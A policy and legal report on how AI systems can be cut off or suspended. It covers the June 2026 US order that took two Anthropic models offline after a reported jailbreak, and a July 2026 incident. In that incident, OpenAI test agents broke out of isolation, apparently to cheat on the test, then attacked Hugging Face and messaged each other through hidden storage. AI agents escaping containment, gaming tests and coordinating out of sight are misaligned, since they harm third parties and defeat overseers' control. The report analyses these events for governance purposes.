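# Interoperability Cutoff and Emergency Suspension of AI Systems as Tools of International Enforcement

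## What it means to cut off or suspend an AI system

An interoperability cutoff stops an AI system from exchanging data, requests or services with other systems, or bars it from a shared market, without necessarily switching it off. Lawyers have not settled on the term. An emergency suspension is a temporary order to stop a system or withhold it from users, which an authority issues before a full investigation because it judges waiting too dangerous. Either could help enforce AI rules across borders, but no international body holds such a power over AI today. Most of what is known about these powers comes from national governments, which do order AI services to stop, and from the operators of shared networks, such as those that carry messages between banks, which do disconnect members.

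### How an AI service reaches its users

A chatbot depends on a long chain of companies, software and equipment. A company first trains a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model gives useful outputs. Running the trained model to answer a request, called inference, requires specialised chips on servers in a data centre, which needs a steady supply of electricity. Many users never deal with the company that made the model. They use another firm's application, which sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules for how one program makes requests of another. If the model works as an AI agent, with limited human involvement, additional software connects it to tools such as a browser, a payment service or a hospital's records.

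The software that connects a model to other systems offers a way to stop the model from acting. The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that a model asked to send an email only emits a request. An ordinary program that holds the password to the mail account has to carry out the request. If someone revokes the password or cuts the connection, the email is not sent, whatever the model produces.

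AI supply chains often run through firms in different countries. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traced these chains through more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations. In one entry, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reaches OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud, so an order to cut ByteDance off might need Microsoft's cooperation as well as OpenAI's. About four in five of the recorded links appear in only one document, and private deals do not appear at all, so a government about to cut off a model cannot be sure it knows who depends on it.

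The harm from a cutoff depends partly on whether the customer can find another supplier. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares layers of the AI supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of suppliers' squared market shares, scaled so that a monopoly scores 10,000. US agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. In July 2026, the use of leading models scored about 1,150 (on data from a single platform that routes requests) and cloud services scored 1,410. Advanced chip packaging, where the Taiwanese firm TSMC holds 90 percent of the market, scored 8,100. The Dutch firm ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, so that layer scores 10,000. Akimitsu adds that losing access to an input is a greater danger here than a price increase. If an input makes up one percent of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises the chip's cost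 by only about one percent, but a chipmaker that cannot get the input cannot make the chip at all.

The concentration of a supply chain is a poor guide to how quickly cutting it off would stop an AI system. If ASML stopped selling lithography machines tomorrow, every model now in service would keep running on chips that are already installed. An order meant to stop a system within hours has to act closer to the running system, for instance on the model, its tools, its servers or their power.

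### Technical and regulatory interoperability

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) distinguishes two senses of interoperability. Technical interoperability is the connection between systems, services or platforms through common APIs and protocols, which let one program send a request to another and use the reply. Regulatory interoperability is deliberate overlap and consistency between rules, as when two countries write the same standard into their laws. Its most practical form is mutual recognition, in which country B accepts a safety approval from country A without testing the product again.

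Cutting the technical link can take effect within seconds. Once the provider disables a customer's access key or a network operator blocks an address, the customer's requests start to fail. Unlike a shutdown, a cutoff may leave the model running for everyone else. Some activity can also continue after the cutoff because, as Perez notes, a halted agent leaves behind tasks it has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent.

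Cutting the regulatory link restricts the sale of a model without changing how it works. If country B stops recognising country A's approvals, for example, B's hospitals may not lawfully buy a model approved in A until B's own examiners have passed it. The cutoff adds costs and legal risk, which fall hardest on small firms. Faveri and colleagues cite the two incompatible mobile phone standards of the 1990s and early 2000s, when Nokia and Qualcomm had the resources to cope with the split and small handset makers did not. A provider willing to break the law could keep serving B over the internet, so a regulatory cutoff may need a technical one to enforce it.

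### One order, two purposes

Authorities might cut off an AI system to stop imminent harm or to press a rule-breaker to comply, and observers easily confuse the two. In June 2026, for example, the US government directed the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models, citing a security concern. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, allowed that the order might be misguided or disproportionate, but still felt the need to argue that it was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally.

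A hypothetical case shows how much the purposes differ. A company in country A runs a model that reads scans and proposes drug doses for hospitals in country B. The company then receives an order to refuse all requests from country B.

Suppose that an overnight update has introduced a fault, and the model now proposes adult doses for infants. The order removes the danger at once. It also forces radiologists to go back to reading every scan themselves, which lengthens queues, and staff who have let their old routines lapse may make their own mistakes. But these problems fall largely on the patients whom the order protects, and the order can end once the company repairs the fault and proves it. A better order would be narrower, either switching off the dosing and leaving the scans or restoring last week's version.

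Now suppose that the model has no fault. Country B agreed by treaty to let foreign inspectors into its largest AI data centres, but has refused them entry. Country A cuts off the hospitals to make B's government give in. The order could be worded identically, but patients now lose a safe tool because of something their government did, and A is using their loss to put pressure on that government. Neither the hospitals nor the company can do anything to restore the service. Schoemaker's *The Off-Switch Problem* describes how the terms of access to AI can change overnight, by decision of a government in which the users have no voice. If the company itself were the offender, for example because it had hidden a bad test result, the pressure would at least reach the right party through its revenue, though the hospitals would still lose the service first.

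*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recommends that governments encourage organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, together with an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download and run domestically. For security-critical work, it recommends regularly testing the switch to the domestic model. Hospitals that took these steps could keep working through an emergency suspension. The same preparations would also make an enforcement cutoff much less effective, so a state that expects to come under pressure has a strong reason to make them, and cutoffs probably lose some of their power each time a government uses one.

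### Why enforcement between states is hard

A domestic court can summon a company without its consent, and officials can enforce the judgment. There is no general equivalent for disputes between states. The Oxford institute ELAC (2023) explains that an international court or tribunal cannot take up such a dispute unless all the states involved have validly consented. A country that turns away inspectors can therefore also decline to be sued, unless it accepted a court's jurisdiction beforehand. White's *Countermeasures and Sanctions* attributes this difficulty to the way international law traditionally works: states take on obligations by consent, and no higher authority imposes them. An injured state is left largely with self-help, including countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take to make another state end a breach.

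The United Nations Security Council comes closest to a central enforcer. Under Article 41 of the UN Charter (United Nations, *Chapter VII Action with Respect to Threats to the Peace*, 2025), the Council may call on member states to interrupt economic relations and "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". A cutoff of AI services seems to fit this wording. But the member states have to apply the measures, and even the troops that Article 42 provides for are theirs. Each of the Council's five permanent members can also veto a measure, so China and the United States could each block action against their own developers. Akimitsu reports that Chinese organisations released 79 and American organisations 68 of the 164 frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) in a sample for 2025.

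Even a government that acts alone needs firms to carry out a cutoff. In the United States, according to an article in Lawfare, the Treasury can make it unlawful for an American firm to deal with a named person or entity, and the Commerce Department can bar the supply of American technology by destination, end use or category of user. The provider then has to shut off access. The effects can cross several borders. After a round of EU sanctions against Russia, the American firm Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian company with Russian ties, and restored them days later, according to another Lawfare article.

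Firms also have this power. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) observes that they can change their interfaces or refuse to serve particular countries. It also stresses that no one in the supply chain is fully independent, since American chip designers and cloud companies depend on Asian factories, which depend on foreign equipment and materials. A state that cuts off another risks retaliation elsewhere in the chain.

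### Due process and proportionality

Due process means that the people and organisations an order affects receive notice of it and the reasons for it, have a chance to answer, have the decision reviewed by someone independent, and get a remedy if it was wrong. Proportionality means that the order does no more damage than its aim justifies, and that no milder measure would have achieved the aim.

In an emergency, some of this has to come after the order, because a model that is giving infants the wrong doses has to be stopped before a hearing can be held. To compensate, the order usually expires soon and is reviewed quickly. Perez describes some of the range of emergency powers in American law on older industries. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency may issue its own emergency order for up to sixty days where a lawsuit is impracticable. A workplace inspector who finds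 an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order.

Haste is a much weaker excuse for skipping safeguards when the aim of a cutoff is pressure. *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies whenever a producer country restricts access to its models. If these protected only governments and the company, they would leave out the hospitals in the hospital case, which have the most to lose but are not the addressees of the order. White notes that states have very limited ways to challenge an international organisation's measures when they think it has wronged them, and cannot sue it before the International Court of Justice. A new international AI body with the power to cut countries off would therefore need its own review procedure.

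Whether a suspension is proportionate depends partly on how it is carried out technically. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for a policy research centre at Georgetown University, advises officials to look for the least disruptive intervention that will halt an incident and to find out who has technical control over it. Disconnecting one chip and cutting the power to a whole data centre are both "kill switches", but cutting the power affects far more people who have no connection to the incident.

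### Seven questions to ask of any order

Perez offers a four-part framework for analysing a power to stop something. It covers the technical means (what someone can stop, where, how fast and with what side effects), the authority (who may stop it), the triggers (what evidence justifies stopping it) and what Perez calls epistemic standing (whose knowledge counts). All four are simple for an escalator. It has a red button, anyone present may press it, the danger is visible, and judging it takes only common sense. With an AI agent, the developer, the deployer that uses it in its own operations and the infrastructure operator can each stop only part of it. The regulated firm largely judges the evidence for itself, and the system may corrupt that evidence.

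Perez had two language models code reports of harm from a public database of AI incidents. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents retained, nobody stopped the system. The exact percentage should be treated with some caution because the database includes only reported incidents. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the obstacles were mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and agents. Perez also found gaps in the law in a survey of forty AI governance instruments. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume.

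Perez treats the right to contest a stop as part of authority, and discusses reopening alongside the four parts. For cross-border orders, it helps to ask separately about duration, review and restoration, bringing the total to seven questions, because a cutoff meant as pressure can otherwise continue with nobody obliged to end it.

1. Who orders the stop? It may be a ministry, a court, a group of treaty members or the provider itself, and the answer includes whether they can make the firms obey.
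2. On what trigger? A dosing fault and a refused inspection are different events. A vague rule lets an authority use one as a pretext for acting on the other.
3. On whose evidence? The provider usually knows the model best and has the most to lose, while the hospitals see the harm and a foreign government may rely on intelligence it will not share.
4. At which point in the chain does the order take effect? This largely decides how many bystanders lose service.
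5. For how long? An order that lapses unless someone renews it puts the burden on the authority. An open-ended one puts it on the users.
6. With what review? It matters who may bring a challenge, who hears it, and whether the order stays in force in the meantime.
7. How is service restored? In the emergency version of the hospital case, the company shows an independent tester that the repaired model gives safe doses. In the enforcement version, country B has to let the inspectors in, and someone has to decide whether they have seen enough.

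## The June 2026 US order that took two Anthropic models offline worldwide

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one AI model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was available to anyone and used classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing weaknesses in important software. The US government ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from accessing either version. By the night of 12 June the company had complied by switching both off for all customers.

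### From release to withdrawal

According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June about a report by its own researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. a government caller gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", but offered no details.

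The models were still running when that deadline passed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. Some later accounts, including Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), say the written order set the 90-minute deadline. If Axios's source is right, the deadline was set in the phone call, and Anthropic had already let it pass when the order arrived.

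Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes its main terms. Anthropic had to obtain a separate licence before supplying either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, set no end date, and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

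### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

Blocking internet addresses outside the United States would not have satisfied the order, because Lutnick had also barred foreign nationals living in the country, including some Anthropic employees. An address also gives at best a rough idea of where a user is. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic could perhaps have checked documents and kept serving customers who proved they were American.

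The worldwide shutdown may also have been what Lutnick wanted. Thezvi's blog post *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes a Wall Street Journal report of a call that evening between Lutnick and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei objected that the order meant the company could not make the model available. "That's the point," Lutnick replied, according to people familiar with the call. On that account, nationality was the legal means of getting a dangerous product off the market. This fits Christakis's view that the United States was not aiming a kill switch at Europe, although Europeans still lost the service. The order was formally an interoperability cutoff against one class of users, but it worked as an emergency suspension of the whole service.

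### How export law came to cover a hosted model

The Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive civilian goods, software and technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the Act's regulations, an American firm that gives controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California is treated as exporting it to the engineer's home country, which is known as a "deemed export". The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can also write privately to a single firm to tell it that it now needs a licence. Its letter to Anthropic was broader than any before it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes how officials have regularly used these "is informed" letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before issuing a public rule.

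The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, allows the government to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

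Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) the day before Bloomberg published the letter and had to infer its legal basis. Rozenshtein found the use of export law plausible on its face, but whether it could support the whole order depended on what the government was treating as the export.

A control would most easily apply to the model's weights, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. But a hosted model's weights never leave the provider's servers, so controlling them would restrict only Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed to repair the fault.

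The government could instead treat the model's answers as the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some answers might help a user build or operate software for a cyberattack. This theory supports blocking those answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government has to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably catch them, which was the point the two sides disagreed about.

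Treating all remote access as an export is harder to defend. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that using software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export control, evidently because members thought existing law was inadequate.

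*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay responding to Rozenshtein, also rejects the theory about answers. Lutnick named the models in the letter, not their answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help produce. Answers that no one has yet requested are at most "potential access" to technology, which the bureau explained in a 2016 rule is not a release. The government's best reply is probably that access would leak the technology itself through distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival on the answers. But programmers can also reconstruct source code, with difficulty, from the machine-readable version of a program, which the regulations still exclude from deemed exports.

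Section 744.22 raises a separate problem because it concerns a list of countries. Mayer Brown accepts that a model with these reported hacking abilities could plausibly interest foreign military intelligence. That would help to justify requiring a licence for China, but much less so for a Canadian hospital. For the same reason, thezvi doubts that the provision supports a worldwide ban.

The Treasury has already used its sanctions powers to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but they may not be a better tool for AI models. The Harvard essay points out that Congress barred their use against "informational materials", which may include a model's output. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* traces the underlying difficulty to officials applying rules designed for separate transfers of an identifiable item to a service that anyone can call at any time.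 Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could at least publish a control with technical thresholds, so that every developer would know which models the control covers.

Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology firm and Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). It argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the department's statutory authority. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the firm that represented it. The legal objections look strong, especially the objection to treating access as an export, but no judge ruled on them.

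### Users and governments abroad

Axios reported that Anthropic was already keeping its best models from foreign adversaries before the order. The order's additional burden therefore fell mostly on people in allied and neutral countries and on foreigners inside the United States.

Organisations in more than 15 countries, including health, power, water and communications providers, had been using Mythos to scan their systems for weaknesses (Rose, Rinke and Payne, *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*). The European Union had negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it access in early June. It lost that access within days (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. The British government spent the weekend after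 the order asking the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

On Monday 15 June, at the Group of Seven summit in France, Lutnick and representatives of several countries discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The first exemptions came eleven days later, and all of them went to American organisations. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that other countries should diversify their suppliers. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he said, but he added that it would be wrong not to learn from it (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*).

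Smaller users had no prime minister who could call Washington on their behalf. Schoemaker mentions an unnamed fraud-detection team, a start-up advising farmers and a public helpline project, also unnamed, that were building on the models on Friday and had lost access by Saturday. Development agencies usually treat access to AI as a matter of cost and infrastructure. Schoemaker adds "revocability" as a third concern and recommends making it easier to switch suppliers.

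The order also cut off people who might have helped to judge the danger. Chatham House argues that excluding foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis. ITPro, citing the Financial Times, reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic declined to submit the next version, Mythos 5.1, to Britain's institute for testing before its September release, although American organisations received access. It is unclear whether the June order influenced that decision.

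### Was the bypass dangerous enough?

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. As Rozenshtein summarizes it, a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Sacks claimed that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. In his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly used export control as a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and paused access.

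Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, had caused no known harm, and had exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known. In later tests, the company found that every other model it tried could also produce the one exploit demonstrated in Amazon's report. It named eight of these models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, is an outside expert, but Anthropic shared the report with her. After reading it, she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

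A defender of the order could accept all of these findings. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so only the safeguards keep Mythos's hacking abilities from the public. If one person can get around them to do something harmless, another may find a way to do something worse, and an official who waits for proof may act too late. Anthropic answered that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses, so applying this standard would halt the release of all frontier models. The company also expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. That expectation is a good reason for a government to have a suspension power ready, but a much weaker reason to have used it in June, when nobody had found such a jailbreak.

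The government could have strengthened its case by publishing its own tests. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, insisted to a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, as the place where such assessments happen (S&P Global, 2026). Yet Anthropic reported that researchers from the same centre had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic described their view fairly, the government's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified the order.

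Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It had received only verbal evidence of the bypass, and the letter contained no specifics. Axios's source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release and the government had not objected. Anthropic still accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had proposed such a power in an essay days earlier, with outside assessment of the model and protection against political favouritism.

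No such statute existed at the time. Members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that invited developers to share frontier models with the government up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and Perez notes that the order expressly did not authorise mandatory clearance. Administration officials still complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

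Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). They asked what tests the department had relied on, whether it had shown Anthropic the evidence and offered it time to fix the fault, and whether unrestricted models had the same ability. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for controls on emerging technology. Kessler later told the House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

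### How access returned

Lutnick first relaxed the order on 26 June, in a second letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter removed the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable stayed offline, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government knew exactly who would use it.

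On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model. It also interrupts harmless programming work more often, so the settlement inconveniences ordinary users.

Perez regards this as a structured reopening, staged and conditional on evidence, which is a fair description of the technical repair. But Anthropic's concessions went well beyond fixing the fault. It promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside official testers, computing power for government research and advance copies of its threat reports. Some of these promises extended existing cooperation, and better testing might prevent another emergency, but none of them repaired the bypass. The members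 of Congress had asked what criteria would end the restriction and who would decide, yet an outsider cannot tell whether the classifier or the concessions persuaded Lutnick to lift the order.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easily others can obtain the technique. A jailbreak that yields only what weaker models already offer would score low on the first measure. Such a scale could give governments a clearer trigger for suspending a model than the one used in June, though they would be unwise to leave the scoring to the companies whose products are at stake.

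The order affected other releases too. On 26 June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, though it was under no comparable directive. Someone familiar with the June events described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime". Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

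### The Pentagon's designation and the fear of retaliation

Critics suspected a grudge because Anthropic was already in court against the administration. The company had sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Just Security dates the designation to February, and Chatham House notes that no American company had received that label before. In a public statement, Anthropic argued that the statute cited in the Pentagon's letter restricted the use of Claude only in work done directly under Pentagon contracts and required the Secretary to choose the least restrictive means of protecting the supply chain.

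Two courts have since reached different results on parallel supply chain risk designations of Anthropic, made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

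The rulings are compatible, since a government can have a real security concern and still act to punish a company. But a company's chances may depend heavily on whether a court examines the security concern or the motive to punish. The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to many developers besides Anthropic, because any developer that hosts or updates its own model can influence how the model behaves. If a court accepts this ability as a sufficient risk, a developer can dispute little except the government's motive.

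The evidence that the June order was retaliatory is mixed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, though an official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level. But the complaint came from one of Anthropic's own large investors, the government soon asked OpenAI to limit a release as well, and Lutnick lifted the controls after eighteen days. Without published test results and stated reasons, foreign governments that lost access had little basis for judging whether the order was a response to a security emergency or part of a domestic feud.

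## The Hugging Face intrusion and where a running system can be stopped

In June, when the US government wanted to bar foreign nationals from two AI models, it knew which company to write to. A month later, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which could not tell who was running them. The developer running the agents had not noticed the attack.

Hugging Face operates a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment it meant to keep isolated. Agents under test reached the open internet and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, apparently to cheat on the test. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents were involved, of which 700 joined the attack.

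### Who detected the intrusion and who stopped it

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of AI software that sorts its security alerts. Its staff closed the weakness, revoked the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and informed the police. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company could not identify the model behind them. It thought the model might be a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight one that nobody was supervising.

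In a statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face's security team and its AI agents with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's servers. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, which at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials, and OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. This was four days after Hugging Face's disclosure and a week after the break-in ended.

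Hugging Face had protected itself but had no means of reaching the agents, and on 19 July agents in OpenAI's tests were still extending their access to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July, but stopping the models took longer. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version. Because OpenAI needed nine days to find everything running on its own computers, an outside authority should not expect a suspension order to take full effect on the day it is issued.

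OpenAI had also passed up an earlier chance to stop the tests. On 27 June, staff following up a security alert saw agents in the same kind of test exchanging messages in a way nobody had planned. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after a more serious compromise, OpenAI took an internal service offline, but it resumed the tests two days later. The company now accepts that some of these early signs could have prompted a faster response. It had the authority and the technical means to stop its own test, but no clear trigger for doing so.

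A regulator with full emergency powers would have done little better on 16 July, because it would not have known whom to order to stop. But it could have required every large developer to check its agents' recent activity and report within a day, which might well have identified OpenAI sooner. Identifiers attached to agents might also have shortened the search, if the agents could not remove them.

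### Six places to stop an agent

Once investigators know whose agent it is, they have to choose where to stop it. The model and the ordinary program that carries out its requests usually run on different firms' machines, and Perez identifies six stopping points.

| Stopping point | Who usually controls it | What a halt there achieves | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Provider | The model produces no new output | Instructions it has already issued |
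| Tool interfaces | Deployer | The agent loses a tool, such as its mail account | The agent, which may retry or find another tool |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud operator | The agent's program stops | The model, for everyone else who uses it; someone can also restart the program elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Provider | The model stops answering requests | The program, including tool requests it has already sent |
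| Chips | Chip maker or regulator | The system loses its processors | Systems on chips that their owners already have, because export controls cover acquisition and not use |
| Electricity | Utility or data centre | Computing at that site stops | Everything the agent has set in motion elsewhere |

The stops near the top of the table can be precise. For example, a deployer can let an agent keep reading a database but prevent it from changing anything. The stops at the bottom affect every customer who shares the equipment, and a sudden power cut may also corrupt the logs that investigators need.

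Existing law barely covers the lower three of the six points. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found no provision in force that covers the servers, the chips or the power supply, and none that provides for halting an agent at several points at once. A single authority with power over all six points would still need a working line of communication to each operator, a set order for the halts and a way to check that each halt had taken effect.

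The July incident added a seventh point, the agents' communication channel, to Perez's list. OpenAI's responders disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had been using to leave each other messages, which made it harder for an agent to pass on anything useful it discovered.

### An agent with payments in progress

Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and the agent starts the day with 100 invoices. By ten o'clock, 25 payments have gone through. Another 15 are with the bank, which will send them in the afternoon. The agent's program has scheduled 10 more for noon, and the model has not yet processed the other 50. An accountant then notices that the agent has acted on a forged email and is sending the money to a fraudster.

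If the provider blocks the wholesaler's access to the model, the agent cannot process the last 50 invoices. The program will still send the ten scheduled payments at noon, since it no longer needs the model for those. Shutting down the model's servers prevents the same 50 payments but also cuts off every other customer using them. Removing the chips or electricity from the model's data centre prevents no more payments and cuts off even more bystanders.

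The wholesaler can do better by revoking the program's bank password, which stops 60 payments unless the program can also use a company credit card. Shutting down the program's server stops the same 60, but the program may resume its schedule if someone restarts it from a backup. If the shutdown destroys the program's record of the payments it has sent, the staff may later pay honest suppliers twice.

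Only the bank can hold back the 15 payments it has already received, and the bank is not one of the six stopping points. No halt can reverse the 25 completed payments. The wholesaler has to ask the receiving banks to return the money, and the fraudster may have moved it by then. Perez calls such completed effects the blind spot of stopping.

The wholesaler should therefore revoke the password, call the bank, save the program's records and only then shut the program down. A foreign authority with power over only the model's provider would stop only half the payments, however quickly it acted.

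### When the weights have already been downloaded

Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology divide possible interventions into levels, from hardware and buildings up to software and communications. Each level has one or more "intervention owners" who can stop the system, and they need not be the company that developed it. On the network, an operator can block a single internet address or disconnect a large number of them.

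The right measure depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the authorities can have that person's internet address blocked, restrict access to the API, block the software that turns the model into an agent, or disconnect the chips involved. An agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge, as happened in July, probably requires several broader measures and more coordination. CSET's researchers advise officials to establish where an incident originates before they choose a measure, and to decide how they will verify that it has worked. Hugging Face could contain the damage without knowing the origin, but it could not have told officials which developer to contact.

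Most of the narrow measures depend on a company that controls the user's access to the model. The June order took effect within hours because Anthropic had kept the weights of Fable and Mythos on its own servers. Once someone runs downloaded weights on their own machines, the developer can't cut off access by closing an account.

Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attackers' activity with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own servers, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. No order to GLM-5.2's developer could have interrupted this defensive work. Nor could an order to a model's developer have interrupted the attack if the agents had been running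 on downloaded weights, which Hugging Face at first thought possible.

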